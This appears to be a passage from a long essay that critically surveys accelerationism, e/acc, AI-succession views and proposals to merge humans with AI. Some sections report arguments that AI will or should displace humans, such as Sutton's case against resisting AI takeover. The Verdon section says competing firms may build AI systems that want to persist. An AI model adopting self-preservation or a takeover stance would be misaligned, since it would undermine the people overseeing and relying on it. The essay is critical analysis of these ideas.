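The argument is persuasive except on biology, where it moves from revising an idea to altering the thing the idea describes. When astronomers gave up the belief that the Sun circles the Earth, the Sun itself did not change. Similarly, a discovery that reasoning can happen without a brain would change what people think a human is, but it would not give anyone a reason to replace a brain. The definition also leaves out newborns and people with advanced dementia, whom most humanists would want to protect first.

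It also has a political difficulty, because slaveholders and colonisers often defended themselves by denying that their victims were fully rational. Glass Bead's *Inhumanism, Reason, Blackness, Feminism* acknowledges that human reason may displace the human, and calls for an account of inhumanism that considers violence.

For AI, Negarestani's argument favours systems that can defend a claim, accept a correction and take part in reasoning with people. It also limits the importance of speed, because he wants revision to go through "communal assessment", and a community cannot assess changes that arrive faster than it can discuss them. He does not say who should own the systems, and he concedes that rationalism is "not a substitute for a political project". In *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, a later summary for friends, Negarestani (2022) added that he now had "some critical objections"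 to the argument, which he left for another occasion.

### Cyborgs and xenofeminists

Feminists had been debating the merging of bodies and machines for decades by then. In "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), the American theorist Donna Haraway used the cyborg, a creature part organism and part machine, as a metaphor for modern life. She argued that science had already blurred the boundaries between human and animal and between organism and machine, so feminists should stop appealing to an innocent, natural womanhood. She knew that cyborgs came out of military research and capitalism, but she thought they need not serve either. Srnicek and Williams rely on the same idea when they propose using capitalist technology for other ends. Haraway was recommending a way of thinking about politics rather than the physical alteration of bodies.

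Laboria Cuboniks, founded in 2014, came closer to having one. Its name is an anagram of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians. Its members were spread over five countries, according to Rietveld Academie's *XENOFEMINISM*. *Xenofeminism* (Heft, 2021) summarises the group's 2015 manifesto as a call to abolish gender, use more technology in reproduction, and welcome alienation. Left-wing writers usually treat alienation, the sense of being cut off from one's true nature, as an injury. The xenofeminists reply that people with no true nature to return to are free to make something else of themselves.

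The manifesto's best-known line, which Helen Hester quotes in her account of it, is "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Its most practical proposals concern hormones, and build on the example of trans people who already obtain and manage their own. ormulum's *cuboniks, the xenofeminist manifesto* (2024), a set of reader's notes, highlights the idea of open-source "wetware", techniques for altering bodies that people would share as programmers share code.

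This is the most convincing case that using technology to alter a body can serve freedom. The person asks for the change, can stop taking the drug (though some effects are permanent), and is the best judge of whether her life has improved. But this case doesn't involve a computer, and an implant that depends on its manufacturer for software would leave the wearer much less in control. Xenofeminists would presumably respond by making the designs open, for AI as well as for implants. They take a long view, and Laboria Cuboniks's *Xenofeminism* calls their politics "a wager on the long game of history".

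The slogan leaves open who decides which parts of nature are unjust. Many hearing parents choose a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, while some deaf people object that they share a language and a community, and that deafness needs no cure. Both sides could claim to be defending the freedom of a child who is too young to be asked.

### What Srnicek says about AI companies

Srnicek no longer likes the word "accelerationism", which made him known. In 2017 he told Gureev that it had become "useless" because it could mean anything to anyone. On the podcast he was not sure he would still call himself an accelerationist, and he said that if he wanted to accelerate anything, it was freedom.

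In the 2017 interview he also said that AI progress might soon stall in another "AI winter", because systems trained for one task failed when given a different one. That was wrong, since a single chatbot can now answer questions about both cooking and tax. He thought the realistic danger was that a few companies with enough data, expertise and money would gain a monopoly over AI. This prediction has held up much better, and it is close to the subject of his latest book, *Silicon Empires* (2026).

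*AI interregnum* (Cerkez, 2026) reviews the book, in which Srnicek divides the AI industry into four layers. The bottom layer is hardware, where Nvidia has held up to 92% of the market for AI processors. Above it are the data centres, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have about 64% of the world market for renting computing power. The upper two layers, the models and the applications built on them, look far more competitive, and as many as 96 organisations released models in 2023. But two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI that year came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Large companies also hire away a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, which avoids the attention of regulators. Srnicek calls this "control without ownership".

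That phrase raises a problem for his earlier proposals. In 2017 he wanted users to own platforms such as Twitter as a cooperative. But if a company can control a start-up without owning it, owning a service might not give the public control of it. A city might own its chatbot and still rent every processor from Amazon, which could raise the price. Public ownership of AI would have to include the chips and data centres to give the public much control, and those are the most expensive parts to take over.

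*Silicon Empires* also changes Srnicek's position on speed. He contrasts an American strategy of developing the most advanced models with a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through many industries. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, he thinks the Chinese strategy may win in the long run, because a technology changes an economy when people use it widely. He attributes China's choice largely to its limited access to advanced chips, according to Public Seminar (2026). If he is right, a country could have the best model and still gain less from AI than its rival.

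The manifesto's claim that capitalism holds technology back is harder to defend now that companies are investing so much in AI. That investment does not weaken its other criticism, that capitalism directs technology toward narrow ends. Srnicek still believes, as he did in 2013, that the important question is who controls the technology, but his new book has a more modest purpose. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) quotes his wish to "offer a map of the terrain in which we must fight".

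### Noys's criticism

Noys thinks the left-wing version of accelerationism shares too much with Land's. His objection starts from work, and he describes labour under capitalism as "both source of value, and squeezed out by the machine". Employers profit from workers and keep trying to do without them. *Nick Srnicek, and Alex Williams (2015) Inventing the Future* (2017), a review of *Inventing the Future*, takes up Noys's phrase and interprets full automation as an attempt to break through this contradiction by speeding it up.

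In his November 2025 preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, his book on the movement, Noys grants that accelerationists were right to challenge the left's fear of technology. But he thinks they mostly replaced it with an uncritical love of machines, which explains no more about machines than uncritical dread does. He traces the fault to Nietzsche and finds Nietzsche's taste for myth and acts of will on both the left and the right of the movement. Borrowing from the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, he calls the result left-wing ethics with a right-wing theory of knowledge. He admits that his own earlier work relied too heavily on will and choice.

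Noys compares accelerationism with Italian Futurism, the art movement that glorified speed and cars and had proto-fascists among its members. He thinks accelerationists, like the Futurists, treat technology as a mythical force. In his view, they lose sight of control over technology, which Marxists used to call control of the means of production, and are left with "the pseudo-solution of merging with technology".

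A warehouse job shows what he means. Suppose a worker wears a headset that shows her which shelf to go to next and how many seconds she has. Replacing it with an implant would connect her more closely to the system, and she might find it more comfortable, but her employer would still set the pace. She would still be one of the "conscious linkages" that Marx saw in the factories, only better connected, and the merger would not have solved any of the problems she had reason to complain about.

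This objection is decisive against treating merger as liberation in itself. It applies more strongly to Land and the effective accelerationists than to Srnicek and Williams, who devoted much of their manifesto to control and very little to merging. The charge of myth-making has more substance, since Srnicek told Gureev that he and Williams treat hyperstition, Land's self-fulfilling fiction, as a tool for giving progress a direction. Noys is less fair to the writers who have turned towards reason and Hegel, whom he accuses of still relying on will. He names none of them, but Negarestani is an obvious candidate, and Negarestani insists that a commitment binds people to consequences they did not choose.

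### The reply, and what it leaves open

Srnicek and Williams can answer that they have been asking since 2013 who controls technology, and that refusing to engage with it would leave it with its current owners. They add that a machine's makers do not permanently determine its uses. Srnicek's favourite example is the inventor of the machine gun, who supposedly thought the weapon was so terrible that it would end war. The example shows that inventors can be wrong about what their inventions will do. But it is an odd choice for an optimist, because the people who put the gun to unexpected use were not the ones its inventor had hoped to help.

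The reply doesn't explain how people would get control. In Typesetter's April 2026 interview, *Conditions Given Rise to the Collapse of Neoliberalism Have Not Changed*, Williams said that the changes of the past decade had confirmed the need for political forces to guide technology, but had not produced a successful left-wing politics in America, China or Europe. He said the book should have put far more emphasis on confronting capital directly. He also regretted leaving out the environmental crisis, an omission that Public Seminar's *Inventing the Future* (2015) had criticised when the book appeared. The omission matters more now that automation depends on data centres that use so much energy and water.

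It is also unclear who would hold those in charge to account. The manifesto defines democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or discussion, and it allows some secrecy and exclusion. Under that definition, whoever is in charge could announce that the goal had been reached. Williams told Typesetter that he would welcome the United States disciplining its technology tycoons as China has. China's government showed that a state can overrule them when it blocked the $34 billion share sale of the payments company Ant Group in 2020. But a government's power over companies does not by itself give citizens a say in what the companies build.

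Merging makes this lack of a say more serious. Synthetic freedom includes being able to afford to leave a bad job, and people can stop using a chatbot or take off a headset. Someone who needs an implant to earn a living, and can only have it removed by a surgeon, has less of this freedom, whether a company or a government runs the software.

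## What do effective accelerationists expect to become of humans?

Effective accelerationists disagree about what will become of humans. Guillaume Verdon, one of the movement's founders, thinks intelligence must leave the biological body to spread to the stars. Marc Andreessen, its best-known backer, insists that markets and machines serve people. Many supporters seem to want better medicine, cheaper energy and fewer regulations, and to have no view on whether people will still be human in a thousand years.

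Some of this vagueness goes back to how the movement began. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon announced e/acc as "Beff Jezos" in a tweet in May 2022, and several users replied by asking what it was. The founders described its origins in a public Twitter conversation in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon and a friend who posts as Bayeslord had spent many nights talking online, often to fewer than twenty listeners. They made fun of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI, and the name e/acc was a joke at their expense. Supporters had less to agree on because the founders didn't write long defences of their principles. Bayeslord said they had been too busy, and that this turned out to give opponents less to attack.

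Verdon also had a personal motive. He said that physics had helped to cause his nihilism, the belief that nothing matters because the universe will eventually run down, and had then pulled him out of it. Some of his talented friends had become depressed about AI, and he wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity". The motive is kind, but he made his forecasts partly to cheer people up, which is a reason to check them carefully.

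### From heat to markets

The movement's founding text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord published on 10 July 2022. Its argument begins with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. A full tank of petrol has plenty. After a long drive the energy still exists, but it has spread into the air and the road as heat and can no longer power the car. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far the energy has spread.

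Verdon and Bayeslord rely on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with energy flowing through it can rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. The founders take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

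They then treat life as an example of the same tendency. Bacteria in sugar water spread the sugar's energy much faster than the sugar would by itself, and a million bacteria do so faster than one, so physics favours things that copy themselves. Intelligence helps living things find energy they would otherwise miss. People form companies and states, which the founders call "meta-organisms", and these compete for resources. Markets move the resources to whichever of them makes itself most useful, so the founders count capitalism as a form of intelligence too, an idea they credit to Land in a footnote.

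The founders also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They conclude that a society adapts best when it allows many different experiments, and that regulators slow this down. E/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by building a larger and smarter civilisation that captures more and more energy.

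### What England showed

England's results are narrower than this. In a 2013 paper he worked out how much heat something must give off when it copies itself. The answer depends on the fact that copying is hard to undo. If a molecule copies itself at rate g and the copies fall back into their ingredients at rate δ, then

Q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Q is the heat released per copy, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Δs is the change in the entropy of the material itself, measured in units of k. One of England's examples was RNA, a relative of DNA. A strand might copy itself in an hour, while the bonds that hold it together last about four years. The ratio is about 35,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. If we leave Δs aside, each copy must release at least 10.5 kT of heat, which is around half of what a cell gets from splitting one molecule of its usual fuel.

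England's inequality gives the minimum energy a replicator must use, much as a car needs at least a certain amount of petrol to get from London to Leeds. Burning twice as much petrol does not take the driver to a better place, and the inequality likewise provides no reason to think that using more energy makes a replicator more successful.

Dissipative adaptation, which England set out in 2015, comes closer to supporting the founders' claim. When an outside force keeps shaking a tangle of molecules, the tangle occasionally absorbs enough energy to jump into a new shape, then loses that energy as heat. Without the energy, it can't easily jump back. Over time, the tangle may end up in shapes that it could reach only by absorbing and shedding a lot of energy. But England's equation also includes terms for how stable each shape is and how easy it is to reach, and these can outweigh the effect.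 The founders' "exponentially favors" is therefore true only when everything else is equal, which is seldom the case.

England and his colleagues tested the idea mainly in computer models of simple chemical mixtures and networks of springs. Some tuned themselves to the energy source, and others didn't. In a 2021 experiment with small robots that flapped their arms inside a ring, England and his co-authors found that the group spent most of its time in arrangements where the flapping jostled it least erratically, which is different from using as much energy as possible.

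Nobody has derived anything comparable for companies or countries. The laws of thermodynamics apply to both, but they hold in every possible future. Entropy would keep increasing even if every government banned AI tomorrow. Fisher's theorem doesn't transfer easily either, because natural selection works by letting most variants fail. An economy can benefit from losing thousands of companies, but humanity has only one civilisation to experiment on.

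England has objected to people drawing large conclusions from his work. In Dan Brown's 2017 novel *Origin*, a futurist uses England's theory to argue that nobody needs God any more. England, who is an observant Jew, wrote a newspaper article saying that his equations had no bearing on the question.

### The Kardashev scale

Verdon measures progress on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for classifying alien civilisations by the power they use. Carl Sagan later made it continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts, so each whole step is a ten-billion-fold increase in power.

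| Level | Power in watts | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity today (about 0.73) | 2 × 10¹³ | All the fuel and electricity people use |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | About 6% of the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| Type II | 10²⁶ | About a quarter of the Sun's output |
| Type III | 10³⁶ | The output of more than two billion Suns |

Humanity would have to use 500 times as much power as it does now to reach Type I. If energy use grew by 2% a year, this would take about 300 years, and Type II would take more than a thousand years after that.

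Growth in energy use would also have to move off Earth fairly soon. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and a Type I civilisation's 10¹⁶ watts would add about 20 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 4. A Type I civilisation that stayed on Earth would therefore overheat the planet, unless its energy came from sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. This supports Verdon's view that growth has to go into space. His case against the human body is strongest there, because machines do not need air and can last through a journey of ten thousand years.

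The scale is an incomplete measure of how well things are going because it counts how much energy a civilisation uses and ignores what the energy is for. A civilisation that used its energy to run hospitals would score the same as one that wasted an equal amount. The scale also penalises efficiency. Verdon's own company, Extropic, is trying to make computers that use much less energy. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pushing compute to the limits of physics* (2025), he turned to these "thermodynamic computers" after running into the limits of conventional computing. They are meant to use the random jitter in electronic components, which ordinary chips have to suppress. If he succeeds, each calculation will take less energy, which by itself would lower humanity's score, although he could reply that people would then do so many more calculations that total energy use would still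 rise.

### Can a physical tendency give anyone a reason to act?

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that people should help. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gave the example of a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the will of the universe is that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about what will happen to her body, but that is no reason to let her die.

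A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that e/accs respond to this objection by changing the subject and arguing that nobody can beat the universe. That argument would be a reason to give up, which makes it an odd basis for a movement that admires ambition.

Verdon gave a better reply in July 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He argued that pleasure and pain are rough signals of whether a living thing is likely to survive, so a burn hurts because burns can kill. People who try to maximise pleasure itself will end up with slot machines, drugs and endless short videos, which exploit the signal without doing anyone good. He would rather aim for survival itself, which he calls persistence, and says he wants civilisation to last as long as possible.

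This deals with part of the objection, because nearly everyone wants to survive and wants something of themselves to continue. Verdon is also right that pleasure is a poor guide to a good life. But people care about pain for its own sake as well as for what it signals. For example, a patient about to have her appendix out wants an anaesthetic, even though she has already heeded the warning by going to hospital and would learn nothing useful from the pain of the operation.

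Persistence is also a different goal from the one in the founding text. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy faster than the forest does but is over in a week, whereas a granite boulder uses almost no energy and lasts for hundreds of millions of years. Verdon connects the two goals by arguing that a civilisation that stops advancing will eventually meet an asteroid it can't deflect. That is a good reason to have a space programme, but NASA didn't need a Type I civilisation to change the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. A society that wanted to last would build some technologies quickly and might well decide not to build others.

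### Verdon's view of the human body

The founding text declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the living tissue that human minds run on, and contrasts e/acc with transhumanism on this point. It names Verdon as one of those who call themselves post-humanists. They think consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars, and that working on this directly is one of the best things a person can do. The founders compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that if earlier species had feared their successors, humans would never have existed.

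The argument requires people to judge their own replacement from the point of view of whatever replaces them. Humans can be glad that they replaced earlier species, but those species gained nothing from it, and a Neanderthal who foresaw the arrival of modern humans would have had good reason to worry.

The founders offer one reassurance, that the successors will be conscious. They suppose that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence becomes complex enough, and that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones. They give no evidence for either claim. If an unconscious system could do the same work with slightly less energy, the competition they describe would favour it. Their theory therefore does not guarantee that consciousness, which they most want to preserve, would survive.

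A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon, calling it a smear to say that he is content with an AI that kills everyone. The commenter says Verdon doesn't expect that outcome, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. Critics should report that value correctly, but an outcome isn't unlikely just because it would be bad. The commenter then identifies the real disagreement as whether markets alone push AI systems towards what people want.

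On Manifold, Verdon was more accommodating towards biology. Hsu asked what he would tell people who are attached to their "ape body" and don't care how wonderful its successors are. Verdon said he understood the feeling, which we would expect evolution to produce, and set out three options. People can stay as they are, but they will become less and less suited to the world and die out. They can change their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI. Or they can merge with machines, through wearable devices or implants. He expects some people to take each path, and he expects there to be machines with no connection to humans as well. He said he was "at peace with all these paths happening".

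He also said that some people are still smarter than the best AI in many ways, and that their brains run on 20 watts while the machines need vastly more. He would like people to work as hard on improving biology as on improving software, for instance by engineering humans to live on Mars. He hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor machines live off the other, and thinks each should consider what the other needs.

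The weak point in Verdon's argument is his claim that people who stay as they are will die out. Hsu joked that they could join the Amish, and Verdon had earlier said that accelerationists are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas. But the Amish, who avoid a good deal of modern technology, have large families and have been doubling in number about every twenty years. By Verdon's genetic measure, they are doing better than San Franciscans. Retired people also survive without being economically competitive, because laws, savings and relatives protect them. Those protections might fail in a world run by superhuman machines, but Verdon would have to show that they would, and he can't do that by appealing to evolution.

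He also offered reassurance about machines that fits badly with his theory. He said people fear a hostile AI because they imagine it as a greedy human, whereas current systems are switched on, do a job and are switched off, and have "little to no interest in self-persistence". Yet he holds that every system tends to maximise its persistence and that competition rewards those that do it well. He accepted that future machines might want to persist. If his general theory is right, companies competing to sell long-running AI systems will probably make some that want to persist, and people's safety will depend on the symbiosis he hopes for.

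### Andreessen and the supporters who like technology

Andreessen came to e/acc from a different concern, that growth had been too slow since the 1970s. In the Twitter conversation of March 2023, he wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist, but called himself an "un-ironic" one. He argued that when an economy stagnates, people can gain only at one another's expense, and politics becomes vicious. He didn't mention leaving the body behind there, and Verdon told him he had described e/acc exactly.

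In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Land, Verdon's pseudonym and Bayeslord among its "patron saints". Its "techno-capital machine" adapts Land's technocapital, but Andreessen believes it works for people rather than discarding them, and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He wants the population to grow to fifty billion, presumably mostly people with bodies, and he expects AI to make people more capable.

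Andreessen had explained a few months earlier that he did not fear AI because it is code that people write, own and control, and because, unlike an animal, it has not spent billions of years fighting to survive. This is a reasonable point about software, but it contradicts the founding text of the movement he was endorsing, in which companies, cultures and minds of every kind are subject to natural selection. If selection acts on everything, as Verdon claims, then AI is also competing to survive. The movement's physics is of little use for understanding AI if Andreessen is right that selection does not apply to it.

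Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* offers a simpler explanation, that e/acc and effective altruism both use shallow philosophy to justify what Silicon Valley wanted to do anyway. Andreessen's firm does invest in the companies that would benefit. That is a reason to be wary of him, but it doesn't affect whether his argument about stagnation is sound.

Ordinary supporters seem closer to Andreessen than to Verdon. One participant in *What is up with e/acc*, another LessWrong discussion, thinks most of them are apolitical people who like new technology and see slowing AI much as they would see delaying penicillin. Another replies that many are openly interested in AI as humanity's successor, then adds that at least Verdon seems to be. No one in the discussion had survey data, so these proportions are guesses.

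Other supporters hope that technology will augment humans. A speaker in the Twitter conversation said that AI would make everyone smarter. He thought ChatGPT had already raised the average IQ, but offered no evidence for this. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* goes much further, describing e/acc as a continuation of the Extropian mailing lists of the 1990s and predicting that it will include brain technology, biotechnology and mind uploading as well as AI. These supporters want humans to change but survive, and they use the e/acc label as readily as those who don't mind being replaced.

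### People who accept succession openly

Some of the most open supporters of succession do not use the accelerationist label. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to invent reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for AI to take over the leading role and should not resist it, and he asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings in servitude.

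Sutton gave his reasons for expecting this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single authority can decide the matter for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will acquire the most resources and power over time. He said the successors might be augmented humans as well as AI systems, and suggested that people could think of AI as their offspring and take pride in it.

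The last step is the doubtful one. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the cleverest people in a country seldom run it, because power also comes from law, loyalty, money and force. A large enough advantage in intelligence might overcome all of these, as it did for humans over other apes. As for the comparison of AI to offspring, parents usually hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect their children to displace them while they are still alive.

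Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, accepts the end of human rule, which many e/accs would deny wanting. Unlike Sutton, he accepts it only if humans give way to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would be glad to let it determine the future in their place. It would have to be conscious and keep creating new abilities and new kinds of value. Faggella thinks companies racing one another are unlikely to produce one, so he rejects the unrestrained speed that all e/accs want and calls for governments to coordinate to keep an unworthy successor from arriving first.

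*‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a Truthdig essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that e/acc and effective altruism have almost the same vision of the future. Torres would place them about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across. The comparison is fair to members of both movements who dream of a vast civilisation of digital minds, but less so to an effective altruist who buys mosquito nets or an e/acc who wants a new nuclear power station.

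### The charge that e/acc asks for human replacement

Palladium's 2023 essay *Make Yourself Human Again* accuses the movement of avoiding the main question. It argues that if supporters take seriously the prospect of AI that can do everything humans can, they are asking for humanity's replacement and extinction, whether they realise it or not. When the essayist put this to accelerationists, the optimists answered that technology had always been good for people, and he felt that they "aren't very curious whether their view is actually true". The others admitted that humans had done well out of technology because nothing else was intelligent enough to compete with them. They expected AI to end that advantage, and thought people might as well go along with it.

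The essayist thinks Land was right about most of this, and does not defend human control. He thinks that once machines can outcompete people at everything, humans cannot count on staying in charge. He advises people to pursue their own ambitions instead of serving grand causes, whether those causes aim to bring about AI or to prevent it. This is a weak response to possible extinction, which would presumably end those ambitions too.

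His charge fits Verdon's founding text, which welcomes a future that may not include humans, though Verdon has never hidden this, so it is a little unfair to call him evasive. It fits Andreessen for a different reason. Andreessen doesn't want humans to be replaced, but he has to explain why systems more capable than people would keep working for them. It isn't enough to say that people write the code, because they also write the code of today's systems, which still surprise them. The essayist, for his part, assumes that human-level AI would be deadly. He also dismisses the hope that people could improve themselves to keep up, calling this a form of extinction, but whether an altered human would still be one of us is too large a question to settle in a sentence.

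Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, thinks that people who sympathise with e/acc have a reason to take the risks of AI seriously. E/accs usually dismiss those risks, but his view follows from what the movement's founders wrote. They hold that competition selects for whatever captures resources best, that biology has no special claim to win, and that nobody can control the result from above. Anyone who believes all three should expect humans to lose their dominant position unless something prevents it. By the logic of Verdon's theory, he has more reason to worry about AI than someone who finds its physics unconvincing.

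## Why do some technology founders call merging with AI the best chance of survival?

Some people who build AI share Samuel Hammond's worry about where competition leads. They believe AI could leave humans powerless or extinct, and to avoid this, they propose that people who cannot beat AI merge with it.

### Altman's argument

The best-known version of this argument is Sam Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge*, which calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first, because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. Humans would then share the world with something smarter than they are, and the two would come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species. He thought merging would avoid this by putting humans and AI on one team whose members all care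 about one another's well-being.

He said the alternative was for humans to become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, hands over to the main system and then has no further role.

Altman defined merging loosely. People could put electrodes in their brains, he wrote, or they could all become "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already started, since phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. These are all examples of reliance, the loosest form of merging. Altman did not like it, and admitted in a footnote that the internet had damaged his attention span and made him angry and unhappy more often. A merger that begins this way does not look much like a team whose members care about each other.

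He ended by asking for worldwide coordination, which he said takes a long time to arrange. This seems to conflict with his claim that the process "probably cannot be stopped". The two are compatible if people can still influence how the process unfolds, but he did not say what governments should agree to do.

### What Altman has said since

In his June 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman still expected humans to merge with AI but no longer relied on it for survival. "The merge happens slowly," he wrote, and he treated fast brain-computer interfaces as one of many inventions that might arrive by about 2035. He thought some people would probably "plug in", while many would live much as they do now. Under his safety plan, which did not require anyone to merge, developers would first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and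 then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone.

In the same post, Altman gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. Eight years earlier, he had cited those feeds as evidence that the merge had begun, so by his own account people first merged with systems that worked against them.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (15 January 2026) announced that OpenAI was joining the company's first funding round and listed Altman among the founders "in a personal capacity". The round raised $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, and the other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested, but Dazed reported that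 its contribution was the largest. Another founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that a device to help people use very capable AI is "equally important as AGI itself", meaning artificial general intelligence.

OpenAI sells AI and has also funded Merge Labs, a company that may one day sell people a way to keep up with AI. OpenAI would profit from customers who used its models through a brain interface, whether or not the interface made them any safer. Those customers would also have to wait, because the Merge Labs launch statement, quoted in *Merge Labs* (Chowdhry, 2026), gives a timescale of "decades rather than years".

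On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) doubts that this is all Altman wants, and recalls that he told the New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. Whatever his motives, the post undercuts his 2017 argument for merging, which assumes that AI will want to be the dominant species. A tool would have no such desire, so nobody needs to merge with superhuman AI to survive if OpenAI can make it and keep it a tool. If OpenAI cannot, Altman has promised something the company does not know how to deliver.

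He also no longer treats the change as distant. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

### Musk on bandwidth, Kurzweil on the cloud

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival, thinks people communicate with computers too slowly. He also owns Neuralink, which makes brain implants. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said the company's long-term aim is a closer partnership between humans and AI through greater bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between them. He put the average person's output at less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody speaks or types that many words in a day. The real figure may be a little higher, since a word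 carries several bits, but this hardly affects the comparison. If an AI system can send terabits per second, he said, even a friendly one would get bored with people, because dealing with them would be "like talking to a tree".

Musk suggested that implants might reach a megabit per second within about five years, which is far beyond anything they do now. At one bit per second, a person would need about 31,700 years to send what a machine sends in one second at a terabit per second. With a megabit implant, she would need eleven and a half days. This is a huge improvement, but she would presumably still be too slow for the machine.

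A faster connection also does not speed up the thinking behind it. Musk partly recognised this. He said that the brain spends much of its effort squeezing ideas into a few words, and that this may be good for people because it makes them choose what matters. He added that with more bandwidth they would probably become more long-winded.

Musk suggested that humans could have a role as the "source of will". In his picture of the brain, the limbic system produces desires for food and sex, and the much more intelligent cortex spends most of its effort satisfying them. He sees phones and computers as a third layer that serves the other two, which makes people cyborgs already, and thinks AI might go on serving human wants in the same way. Neuroscientists consider this layered picture far too simple, but Musk is right that a more intelligent system can work for a less intelligent one. However, the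 cortex depends on the same body as the limbic system, while an AI system in a data centre can keep running even if its user starves.

Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Musk still presents Neuralink as a way to keep pace with superintelligent AI. She adds that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to wait to have children until implants can make them more intelligent.

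Ray Kurzweil is more hopeful than frightened. In 2005 he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps these dates and describes the steps he expects in between. In the 2030s, he writes, microscopic robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. He compares this with the growth of the neocortex in humanity's ancestors, which made language and art possible. Additional, artificial layers would let people have thoughts that nobody can have today, and AI would not be a rival because it would be part of people.

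Kurzweil bases his dates mainly on the falling cost of computing, which has dropped at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades. This trend is good evidence about how much computing people will be able to afford, but little evidence about whether anyone can put millions of tiny robots into a living brain without causing a stroke. Kurzweil also now has a professional interest in the question. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain interface made of nanoparticles that users would snort.

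### Competition between people

D. Scott Phoenix, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, wants people to merge with AI because he thinks AI that stays separate from them will replace them as it keeps getting smarter, faster and cheaper. Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026) gives this reasoning in its summary of his April 2026 talk at the TED conference. Phoenix expects implants to spread through workplaces. "Someone you work with will get it first," he said in the talk, which SoylentNews (2026) quotes from a Politico article. He predicts that others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in because people with implants will be hard to compete with.

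Phoenix compares the merger to the origin of mitochondria, which does show that an absorbed partner can last. But mitochondria have lost nearly all their genes and cannot live outside the cell. If AI is the larger partner, people might survive as mitochondria do, which is not the kind of survival most of them hope for. Cells that stayed separate, such as bacteria, also survived.

His prediction about the office may well come true, and it explains why people would get implants, but it doesn't show that they would be better off. If one lawyer in a firm gets an implant that doubles her speed, she will win more clients. Once all her colleagues have one too, her clients may get cheaper advice, but she will have lost her advantage and will still have a device in her head that, unlike a phone, she can't put away for the weekend.

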